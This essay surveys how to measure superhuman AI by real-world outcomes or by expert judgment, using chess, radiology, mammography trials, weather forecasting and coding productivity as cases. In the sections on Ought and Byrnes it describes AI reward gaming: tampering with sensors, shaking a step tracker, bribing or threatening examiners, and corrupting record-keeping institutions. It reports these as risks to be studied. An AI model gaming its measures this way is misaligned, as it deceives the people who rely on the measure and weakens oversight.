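# Measuring superhuman AI by real-world results instead of expert judgment

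## What it means to score an AI system by its results

An outcome measure scores an AI system by what happened in the world after it acted, such as whether the patient recovered, the program kept running, or the trade made money. People more often score AI systems by expert judgment, a specialist's rating of an answer or action, usually given before anyone knows how things turned out. Expert judgment is faster than waiting for results, and it works well while the specialist knows more than the system. It starts to fail when the system becomes superhuman, meaning better at a stated task than the best human experts, because a disagreement may then be the expert's mistake.

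### The chess case

David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses a thought experiment to explain how expert grading fails. In 1970, the chess program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but could not compete with grandmasters, the holders of the game's highest title. Someone tracking progress from then on could have asked grandmasters to grade each program's moves and counted how often it found the best one or avoided a blunder. For decades, those grades would have ranked the programs about right. By the late 1990s they would have stopped working, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win, and ten years later every engine would have been stronger than the people grading it. People actually measure chess programs by having them play games and counting the results, and that method never had this problem.

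In 1982 Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec designed a real test close to the imaginary scheme, with 24 chess positions. Players had two minutes per position, and the designers fixed one best move in advance for all but two of the positions (Kopec Chess, *Bratko-Kopec Test*). Human players found anywhere from 2 to 21 of the moves, and stronger players found more, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. About ten years later Benn and Kopec ran six programs through the test (*The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*). Four of the six also had ratings on a Swedish list, which drew on hundreds of games for each program. The test put those four in the same order as the list, with two of them tied, although its ratings were roughly 170 to 260 points higher. So for these four programs, which were still weaker than a grandmaster, 24 expert answers gave nearly the same ranking as hundreds of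 games.

The test also could not separate a program that found 17 moves from one that found all 24, because any score from 17 to 24 earned the same rating, "2400+". Benn and Kopec also suspected that programmers had tuned their programs to the 24 positions. Regan reports that modern engines solve the twelve tactical positions instantly, while the twelve strategic ones still take them some effort. ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* says the test has lost its significance.

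Game results kept working as a measure because nobody has to judge whether a move was good. The Elo system used in chess turns wins, draws and losses into a rating. Its formula predicts that a player rated x points above an opponent will take a share 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the game points, or just under 76% for a gap of 200. A player who takes more than the predicted share gains rating points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) used such ratings to date when machines passed the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, but one match does not show that it was the stronger player overall. The best machine rating passed the best human rating only in 2006, at 2902 against 2851, and by July 2020 it had reached 3558.

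By the formula, a machine with that last figure should take about 98 points in every 100 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882, the highest rating any human had reached. That calculation assumes a single scale for people and machines. Regan warns against this assumption because games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, and there have been at most a few hundred notable human-computer games under tournament conditions. Results therefore rank engines reliably against each other but less reliably against people. Meanwhile, engines have begun to grade people. Bratko later worked with Matej Guid on a project that used an engine to grade the moves of world champions.

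Chess engines that are too strong for any human can still be scored by their games against other engines. Manheim stresses that this method does not work in fields without an opponent, and most of the work people want from AI systems is in such fields.

### Three ways to score the same answer

Outside games, evaluators have three ways to score an AI system, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same answer.

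An AI system is usually scored by its agreement with experts. Specialists label a set of cases, and the score is the share of the system's answers that match. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the label is typically whatever most of the specialists chose, and that in a field like medicine this majority view is not an objective fact. Where the specialists disagree a lot, even another expert scores badly against the label, and may do no measurably better than someone labelling at random. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that treating human labels as the truth already assumes that the human is better than the model.

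Evaluators can instead show experts the system's output and ask them to rate it. This gives the system more credit than measuring agreement does, because people can often recognise a good answer that they would never have found themselves. Mathematics is the clearest example, since a human may be able to check a proof that no human could have written.

The remaining way is to score by results, with an outcome measure.

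An invented case, adapted from an example by Manheim, shows how scoring by results can differ from scoring by expert judgment. A hospital has chest scans from 1,000 patients, and its radiologists find cancer in eight. Four more patients have tumours so faint that no radiologist can see them, even when someone points to the spot. One AI system gives the same answers as the radiologists, while a better system flags all twelve patients.

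| Way of scoring | What settles the score | System that copies the radiologists | System that sees the faint tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | The radiologists' earlier labels | 1,000 of 1,000 right | 996 of 1,000 right |
| Expert ratings | A panel that re-reads each scan with the system's answer in hand | 1,000 of 1,000 right | 996 of 1,000 right |
| Results | Who has a visible tumour a year later | 996 of 1,000 right | 1,000 of 1,000 right |

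The four extra flags count as false alarms against the labels. The panel also sees healthy tissue in those four scans and marks the better system down again. A year later the four patients have tumours that any radiologist can see, but the ranking reverses only if somebody goes back to the old scans and compares, which Manheim thinks unlikely. Otherwise the hospital's records show the better system performing slightly worse than its own staff, and the hospital may well buy the other one. The table is also right only if nobody treated the four patients in the meantime, since successful treatment would have prevented the visible tumours that the score depends on.

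Treatment advice is even harder to score by its results than diagnosis. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to give it, so there will be no result to show whether the system was right.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to catch errors without experts or results, by looking for contradictions in a model's answers. It starts from the view that human judgment is a poor substitute for the truth once a model is superhuman. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposite valuations to equivalent boards, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they had added a felony to the record. A contradiction proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Finding no contradictions is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because a system can be consistent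 and still mistaken. The checks also don't measure how far a good system is ahead of people.

### Why a perfect score separates nobody

Suppose the experts' answers are all correct. A test that humans wrote can still lose its use, because it has a highest mark.

The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2026 is a recent example. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), Huawei and Xiaohongshu each said that their AI system had earned full marks. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other models in his own test and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks. A full score shows that a contestant can solve those six problems, but not whether the contestant could barely solve them or could have solved much harder ones. The six AI systems and seven teenagers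 may therefore differ greatly in ability despite having the same score.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a formula for how well a test question tells systems apart, d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best current systems. The function φ peaks at zero and falls off on both sides, so a question separates systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. Every strong system passes a question that is far too easy, and every system fails one that is far too hard. The last term, z, is the degree to which the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their systems to it. As c rises, more questions become too easy to separate the best systems, so the score becomes less informative each year even though it is calculated correctly.

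This model assumes the shapes of its curves and is not fitted to data, but its mechanism is hard to dispute. Esposito and Zhang argue that writing harder questions, the obvious fix, requires scarce people and that the cost rises ever more steeply as the systems become more able. Once systems surpass the best expert, writing harder questions mostly becomes impossible, because somebody has to know the right answer. The exceptions are fields where people can check an answer they could not have produced.

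Results can also have a ceiling. Manheim thinks self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers, and he counts that as a good, measurable outcome. But these cars keep to the speed limit, so accident counts on ordinary roads can't show whether they would still be safer than people at far higher speeds. A car that is slightly safer than a human and one that is far better could therefore have nearly the same accident record.

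### Superhuman at what, compared with whom

Manheim uses "superhuman" for systems that are far better than the top humans. Levels of AGI, a scheme Google DeepMind presented in 2023, instead reserves the word for systems that outperform 100% of humans, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the same threshold. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme, including its examples of superhuman systems in a narrow field: the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system with general abilities that is more capable than large organizations of humans.

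A claim that a system is superhuman therefore has a definite meaning only when the task, the group of humans and the conditions are stated. For example, contestants at the olympiad must be under 20, so a system that beat all of them would have beaten the best young contest-solvers in the world but no professional mathematicians.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions, answer format and access to tools. A system's score is the percentage of people it beats in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These conditions are fair, but the sample represents the general public, so a system in the 99th percentile might still do worse than any competent radiologist at reading a chest scan. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely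 to capture the full range of human ability. They also note that the software around a model changes its score, much as a calculator changes a person's.

Loose comparisons between AI systems and people have already led to contradictory conclusions. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* showed how to infer, from imperfect human labels, whether a model is closer to the unseen truth than the human labellers are. Under its assumptions, a number of language models of the time were superhuman with high probability. Two years later, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that there was no real evidence for such claims, because the tests favoured the systems or compared them unfairly with people. It added that nobody could claim the reverse either, since the proper experiments did not exist.

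### Results outside games, and the words for them

A chess game is an unusually convenient result because it ends within hours, nobody disputes who won, and two engines can play thousands of games. Four kinds of result recur in work on AI systems, and each lacks some of that convenience: whether an experiment succeeds, such as a laboratory making a compound that a system proposed and testing whether it works; whether patients recover; whether code keeps running once people depend on it; and how much money a system earns by trading or running a business.

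The hospital example can illustrate these difficulties, which have standard names. Suppose the hospital installs the better system, and a year later fewer of its patients have died of lung cancer.

The *comparator* is what the hospital measures the system against, such as radiologists working unaided, an earlier model, or the hospital's usual practice. *Attribution* means working out how much of a result the system caused. If the hospital also hired two excellent surgeons that year, they may have caused some of the fall in deaths. More generally, *confounding* occurs when the compared groups differ in something besides the system that also affects the result.

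*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The hypothetical system finds four extra cancers per 1,000 scans, so a study of 200 scans would include fewer than one of these cancers on average and could easily miss the benefit.

The *outcome lag* is the time between the system's action and the result that scores it, here a year. To avoid the wait, the hospital could use a *surrogate*, an early and easily measured signal that replaces a later result, such as the number of early tumours that doctors confirm within a month. But this risks the problem that *Goodhart's law* describes, in which a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. If the hospital rewards the system's maker for each confirmed early tumour, the maker has a reason to tune the system towards tiny growths that would never have harmed anyone, which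 would raise the count without reducing deaths.

Another way to avoid the wait is *process supervision*, which judges a system on the steps it takes instead of the final result. A radiologist might check which part of the scan the system relied on and whether its reasoning makes sense. This makes a human expert the judge again. A *frontier model* is the most capable model available at a given date. With a lag of a year, the hospital's figures may describe a model that was at the frontier when it read the scans but no longer is.

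## When results are a better yardstick than experts, and when they are not

Anyone scoring an AI system must first decide whether results are a suitable measure. Researchers have mostly debated this question for training, when developers shape what a system does, and only some of their arguments also apply to measurement.

### The ceiling that human raters set

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a reward, a number that measures how well it did. For chatbots, the reward has largely come from people who read the system's answers and pick the better ones. David Silver and Richard Sutton call this "human prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), because the rater decides before anyone has seen what the answer leads to. They argue that prejudgement usually limits how good a system can become. If the system finds a better strategy that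 the rater doesn't appreciate, the rater marks it down and training steers the system away from it.

Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, meaning signals that come from the environment after the system has acted. The reward could come from the user's resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, from exam results for a language tutor, and from measured strength for a system that designs materials. People can supply grounded signals too. Someone who eats a cake and says it tasted good is reporting a consequence, whereas a chef who reads the recipe and predicts it will taste good is prejudging it. By this definition, a patient's report of less pain counts as a result, although it is still an opinion.

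Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more using feedback from a program that checks whether proofs are valid. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker gives immediate and almost always correct feedback, which is available for hardly anything outside mathematics and games. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems of this type never made the leap from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems. They expect newer systems, which can operate computers and laboratory equipment, to do so, but their paper reports no experiment that tests this. According to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*, which cites an April 2026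 WIRED interview with Silver, he still held this view a year later.

In the same paper, Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained a thousand years ago on human reasoning and expert answers. It might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and an evaluator who graded it against the experts of the day would have given it high marks. People got past such ideas by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system without that contact with the world would become an echo chamber of existing knowledge.

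Expert judgment probably stops being reliable at a lower level of AI ability in medicine than in mathematics, where people can check proofs they could not have written. A doctor sees what happened to a patient but not what would have happened under another treatment.

### The same argument in medicine

Kaul and Khurshid (2026) apply the argument to doctors in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*. In the 1990s, they write, medicine began to base decisions on trial data and rely less on individual experts' opinions. They think medical AI has gone back to the old habit, because developers train and test their systems on textbooks, guidelines and clinicians' ratings, and seldom on what happened to patients. In a published review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they found 789 that nominally dealt with choosing treatments. About 89% of those took the right answer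 from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests of treatment that drew on real patient outcomes.

One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples shows how relying on a written authority can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. A published case report describes a 28-year-old woman whose repeated inflammation of the pancreas cleared up after doctors gave her ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. The researchers turned her case into a multiple-choice question and ran it through the two automated checks behind RxQA, a set of test questions about medicines. In these checks, a language model compares the proposed answer with the drug's official label. The answer "ineffective" passed both, because labels cover approved uses and this use was not approved. When they attached the case report, the same model switched to "effective, with low certainty". It still answered "ineffective"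 for an invented patient whose illness seemed to come from alcohol, so it was reasoning sensibly from the text it had. The example exposes a gap in the automated checks, though pharmacists also review the real RxQA questions and might have caught the error.

Kaul and Khurshid's analysis of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, shows more generally that an evaluator cannot tell from agreement alone whether a model or clinicians are the better judges. The language model GPT-4.1 grades the answers in HealthBench, and OpenAI justified this by showing that it agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was factually correct. All three agreed in 3,380 of them. If they were right in all of those cases and GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the others,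 the model would be 66% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was instead right every time, the clinicians would be 78.5% accurate. These scenarios are deliberate extremes, not estimates, but both fit the recorded labels exactly.

Experts may also leave out much of what they know when asked to grade. In a related test, HealthBench Professional, about 86% of the clinicians' grading criteria on clinical facts or decisions came straight from a passage in a guideline or similar document. Yet large studies of actual practice find that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Part of that gap is ignorance or outdated training, but Kaul and Khurshid suspect that part is judgment about individual patients, which the clinicians left out of their criteria.

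Kaul and Khurshid propose testing a system on real treatment outcomes, but only by having it predict the results of randomised trials that researchers have already run. They avoid putting AI into new trials because of the ethical and practical difficulties. Using finished trials also avoids the problem in the earlier example of a drug that doctors refuse to give, because the patients have already taken it. However, the system may have read the published results during training, as they warn, and it can only be tested on questions that somebody once thought worth a trial. Trials can also be flawed because patients drop out or because the volunteers are unlike ordinary patients. Kaul and Khurshid respond that these flaws are known features of a trial's design, so a model can learn how much each one biases the result and correct for it. They keep human judges for empathy, social norms and ethics,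 where people are the final authority.

### The case for judging the work itself

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by the AI research organisation Ought, argues for the opposing view. It points out that people often trust work before they have seen any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to open correctly in space, although nobody had deployed one like it, because they understood each module and each step of the plan. Ought wants AI systems to be built from steps that a person can check. For example, to say whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system would search for studies, test each for relevance and bias, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. A supervisor can judge each step long before anyone knows whether the supplement worked.

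Ought gives two reasons not to rely on results. First, many of the tasks that matter most, such as forecasting decades ahead, making government policy and researching how to make AI safe, have no usable results, because gathering them is expensive or impossible. Second, results are plentiful for keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations and designing toxic molecules. Developers who rely on results will therefore improve AI fastest at work that society needs less or would prefer to slow down.

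The other reason is that AI systems can game the measures. Nobody can write down a complete measure of what people want, so developers use stand-ins that record whether things seem good. A sufficiently capable system that pursues one of these stand-ins will eventually find it easier to tamper with the sensors, or corrupt the institutions that keep the records, than to do the work.

Silver and Sutton offer partial answers to the problems of distant results and gaming. For distant results, they expect systems to learn to estimate long-run success from the early part of a record, and to build models that predict the consequences of their own actions. Somebody still has to check those estimates against actual long-run results, and hardly any are available for a thirty-year policy. For gaming, they propose a reward that adapts. A second layer of learning would track the user's satisfaction or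 distress and change the mix of signals that the system pursues, so that a system told to make paperclips would receive a new goal before it did great damage. They compare this to managers revising a target when they see staff gaming it, and admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to want what people want), thinks this answer fails. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he examines the proposed rewards one at a time. A fitness assistant rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. A language tutor rewarded for the result of a Spanish exam five years away can bribe or threaten the examiner. User feedback has a similar problem, because a system rewarded for signs of happiness gains by forcing people to show them or altering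 people so that they do. Byrnes interprets the adaptive layer as a way to select among many possible mixtures of signals. He argues that a capable system would behave dangerously under every mixture, so choosing among them cleverly would not help.

Byrnes's argument is about future systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. In replies to commenters, he distinguishes these from the language models of the time, which got most of their habits from human text, with, as he put it, a bit of reinforcement learning added on top. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up from June 2025, he expects the problem to return in full with the newer systems, because developers will write their reward in program code, which captures far less of what developers mean than ordinary language does. His examples are therefore predictions, and how much weight they deserve depends on whether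 the system could seize a tracker or intimidate an examiner.

Byrnes does not side with Ought either. Google DeepMind has studied a method called MONA, which rewards a system only for near-term effects and has an overseer judge its longer plans. Byrnes finds it too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that highly capable AI probably needs long-term goals, but he regrets this because the strategies that humans can't follow are useful and dangerous for the same reason.

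Ought similarly concedes that developers can almost always improve a system on any single metric by training all of it directly on that metric, and that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced the more structured ones. It hopes process-based systems will be good enough for developers to adopt them in high-stakes work, perhaps with some pressure from laws and professional norms.

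One argument for judging by results is that a supervisor who approves only steps that make sense to experts will also approve the experts' shared mistakes and reject correct steps that no expert understands. Ought's reply is to break the work into pieces small enough for a person to judge and to give the supervisor AI tools. It is unclear whether that works for a discovery whose parts are all unfamiliar.

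### Where expert judgment comes from

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues defend experts more generally in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, published by the company Forum AI in 2026. They call expert judgment "epistemically irreplaceable" for high-stakes subjects such as healthcare, defence and finance. They interview specialists, record their reasoning, and train automated judges to apply the same standards to AI answers. Forum AI builds such evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

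In the trial on AI news reporting, experts judging whether answers were neutral agreed at 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The automated judge matched the experts' consensus with a score of 0.86 out of 1. Here too, success means agreeing with experts. That is reasonable for neutrality, because it is hard to imagine a later event that would prove a news summary neutral. For medical or financial advice, the same method would reproduce the experts' mistakes.

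The research that Goldfarb and colleagues cite also suggests that experts can't simply take over wherever results run out. They rely on a 2009 study by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is trustworthy when a field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. That feedback mostly consists of results. A radiologist, for example, improves by learning which shadows turned out to be tumours. Where no results come back, experts have little to learn from, and the paper itself gives long-range political prediction as a field in which expertise tends to break down. It adds that people do better there with structured methods and regular calibration, but calibration also requires results, because it involves comparing forecasts with what happened.

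Experts are most useful when a field has produced plenty of past results but the case at hand has not produced one yet. An experienced engineer can judge a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge. This advantage shrinks as AI systems use methods no one has tried, because the engineer's experience comes from other kinds of bridge.

### Training on results and measuring by results

Silver, Sutton, Ought and Byrnes write mainly about what a system should learn from. Their arguments carry different weight for an evaluator, who wants to know how good the finished system is.

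The limits of expert judgment affect both training and measurement. In training, they keep a system from developing an ability. In measurement, they lower the score of a system that already has the ability, as when a panel of radiologists marks down a system for detecting tumours that the radiologists can't see. An evaluator can correct the measurement error by scoring the same system again with a better yardstick.

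AI systems learn to game a measure mainly by being trained on it. Byrnes's fitness assistant shakes the tracker because it was rewarded for steps. If developers instead trained the assistant on expert reviews of its advice, and an independent evaluator then counted its users' steps, nothing in the training would have taught it to inflate the count. This protection weakens if the developers compare fifty versions by step count and release the one that scores highest, because choosing among many versions is a slow form of training. It also weakens if the evaluator's figures decide who gets paid.

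A shortage of results hampers both training and evaluation, but training usually needs far more of them. AlphaProof learned from a hundred million proofs, while a study comparing a system with an alternative may need a few thousand cases. A field can therefore have enough results to evaluate a system but too few to train one. Medicine also has the opposite problem. It has huge numbers of patient records, but sicker patients got different treatments, so comparing their results can be misleading. Kaul and Khurshid therefore recommend patient records for training and randomised trials for evaluation. Their example of a suitable training set covers about 400,000 critical care patients.

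Developers can therefore accept Ought's preference for checkable steps without sharing all its doubts about results. They could train a system on steps that experts approve and keep the results aside to measure it. Results are a much more reliable measure when nobody has trained on them, and the two camps need not disagree about using them this way. Ought's objection that long-range work lacks results still fully applies, because evaluators need results too.

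### Five conditions for scoring by results

These arguments suggest that results are a better yardstick than expert judgment for a particular task when they arrive soon, there are many of them, someone records one for every case, the evaluator can attribute the results to the system, and every possible failure is recoverable.

The conditions matter in different ways. Late or scarce results make a score slow or imprecise, which an evaluator with time and money can often fix. Gaps in the record make a score misleading, however many cases it includes. For example, if a hospital records results only for patients whose doctors followed the system's advice, the score leaves out the cases that would show whether the system knows more than the doctors do. Trouble attributing results is misleading in the same way. The last condition concerns whether anyone should collect the results at all, because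 some failures would leave no one to learn from them, and scoring a failure afterward doesn't undo the damage.

AI weather forecasting and long-term policy advice lie near the two ends of the scale.

| Condition | AI weather forecasting | Policy advice over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Results arrive soon | Within about two weeks | After decades |
| Results are many | Thousands of places, every day | A few adopted policies |
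| Somebody records every case | Yes, even if nobody used the forecast | Only where a government took the advice |
| The evaluator can credit the system | Yes, as a forecast doesn't change the weather | Wars, prices and later governments also shape the result |
| No failure is unrecoverable | Evaluators can score forecasts that nobody acts on | Some policies can't be reversed |

A weather model predicts temperature, wind and pressure at points all over the globe. Weather services later combine readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations into a map of the actual weather, and evaluators calculate how far each forecast missed. Evaluators test every model on the same weather, so they can compare two models without running a randomised trial or asking a meteorologist which forecast looks more plausible. In 2023 Google DeepMind used this kind of score to compare its AI model GraphCast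 with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, altitude and forecast length. In 2024 the company reported that a later model, GenCast, beat the Centre's set of many parallel forecasts on about 97% of 1,320 combinations. The Centre put its own AI model into daily service in February 2025.

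Even in weather forecasting, results are an imperfect yardstick. Developers train many of these models to reduce their average error, which favours smooth, cautious forecasts that understate violent storms. Extreme storms are also rare, so there are too few results to judge forecasts of the events people most need to know about.

An evaluator can sometimes change the task to meet more of the conditions. In Kaul and Khurshid's proposal for medicine, the system predicts the results of finished randomised trials. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for results or put patients at risk, and the trials have already separated the treatment's effect from other causes. The score measures how well the system predicts treatment effects, but a finished trial can't show how well patients do when their doctors use the system.

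Advice on a pension system or a climate treaty meets none of the five conditions, so results can't be the main yardstick. Experts' record in long-range political prediction also gives little reason to trust their review of the reasoning as a substitute. An evaluator can instead split the advice into claims that can be checked at different dates. If an adviser recommends a pension reform because it will raise the share of people working past 65, it should also predict how much that share will rise next year and the year after, which can be checked against published statistics. Accurate predictions are some evidence that the adviser understands pensions. They are much weaker evidence that it is right about year thirty, because an adviser can predict next year's figures well and still miss the slow changes that decide how the reform turns out.

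## Choosing the result to measure: experiments, patients, code and profits

An evaluator who scores a system by results still has to choose which result to measure. For a system that helps radiologists read breast scans, the evaluator could count how often it agrees with a doctor, how many cancers the clinic finds, how many cancers surface later in women whose scans looked clear, or how many women die of breast cancer. Agreement can be measured the same day. Deaths take many years to count, but preventing them is the reason for scanning. Software, laboratory work and business have a similar range of results, from those that are easy to record to those that people want. An evaluator who measures only the easy ones gets an answer sooner but learns less about whether the system achieves what people want.

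### Patients: the Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured the cancers that screening found and those that surfaced later. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the public screening programme to one of two groups, and later excluded 19. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The system also helped them spot suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared radiologists with and without the system, and did not measure how the system performed alone.

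*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) compares the trial's three published analyses. The last, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), covers interval cancers, cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Result | With the AI system | Without it |
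|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Not an endpoint | Not an endpoint |

Agreement with doctors is the easiest result to measure, because a developer can test a system on old mammograms without running a trial, but it can be misleading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography system, apparently the one that MASAI used. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. A developer who tested only on cancers found by screening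 would have reported clear progress, although the system had become no better at flagging interval cancers.

Counting the cancers found in a live trial avoids this problem, because radiologists who use the system can find cancers they would otherwise miss. In MASAI they found 29% more, and their reading workload fell by 44%. But this measure counts every cancer found as a benefit. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of colonoscopy, which can find bowel growths that develop too slowly ever to harm the patient, and others so aggressive that finding them does not save the patient. Finding a disease that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes people to unnecessary treatment. Kaul and Khurshid also note that randomised trials of screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer showed less benefit than doctors had expected.

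Interval cancers are a better measure of harm. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds, and more of the women who have them die, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Even a perfect reader could not prevent them all. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that a fast-growing tumour may not have existed at the time of the scan, and that mammography cannot detect some tumours that did.

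The MASAI trial tested whether AI-supported reading was much worse than the usual practice, defined in advance as a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The system therefore narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with the AI system had a higher sensitivity, meaning that it found a larger share of the cancers. Its sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Extra cancers found at screening raise this figure even if they were harmless, because they increase both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the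 next screening. Some might have surfaced years later, in which case finding them early may save lives, while others might never have surfaced.

An expert panel takes the optimistic view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a tumour that would have stayed small for thirty years may look the same when doctors find it. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint, so the system's effect on them is unknown.

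Radiologists' decisions also limit what this kind of trial can show about a superhuman reader, because a woman has further tests only if a radiologist agrees that something looks wrong. If the radiologist dismisses a faint tumour that the system flagged and the tumour is found a year later, it counts as an interval cancer in the AI group.

### How rarely medical AI studies measure results

Kaul and Khurshid's count of 16 in 4,609 is correct, but the denominator makes treatment tests based on real outcomes look scarcer than they are. The 4,609 are all the peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025 that Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found for *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*. That total therefore excludes image-reading systems like MASAI's. Many of the studies had nothing to do with treatment,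 and 1,704 of them gave the models exam-style tasks.

A fairer denominator is the 180 studies that tested treatment in a form other researchers could reuse. Of these, 98 took the right answer from guidelines, 58 from human opinion and 16 (about 9%) from real outcomes. None of the 16 used outcomes from a randomised trial. If one-off studies are included, 51 of the 789 studies that nominally dealt with treatment (about 6%) used real outcomes, and four of those drew on randomised trials. A language model first sorted the studies by their titles and abstracts, and Kaul and Khurshid checked its classifications, so the exact numbers could shift a little.

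### Code: from passing tests to finding users

Software passes through more steps than a scan does, and computers record most of them. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to a shared program. Automatic tests run on the change. If a colleague approves it, the team merges it into the program. If it causes trouble, someone may revert (undo) it. The team eventually packages merged changes into a release, which people may or may not use.

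Passing tests is the easiest result to record, but tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases in which AI systems scored well on standard tests but proved less useful in practice. In one case, nearly 40% of a coding assistant's solutions had security vulnerabilities.

Merged changes are a popular measure among managers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers had the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

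The count approached double its old level in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. With strict controls for the calendar month, they put the gain at about 1.5 times the earlier level, and they estimate that developers reached double only after roughly nine months of use. They also checked whether developers had worked more or split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the rise, and the added pull requests were larger, with proportionally more new features and bug fixes.

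This is strong evidence that the developers produced more code that the company accepted. But He and colleagues do not claim to know the exact size of the effect, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. They also think the company's results are closer to an upper limit than to an average, because it paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments.

The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging, which suggests that the extra code wasn't noticeably worse. But there were more changes, so a flat rate still means more faulty changes in total. Developers also revert a change only after somebody notices the fault, so a change that makes the program harder to maintain might never be reverted.

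Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also measured releases and users. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards. The figures below are the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

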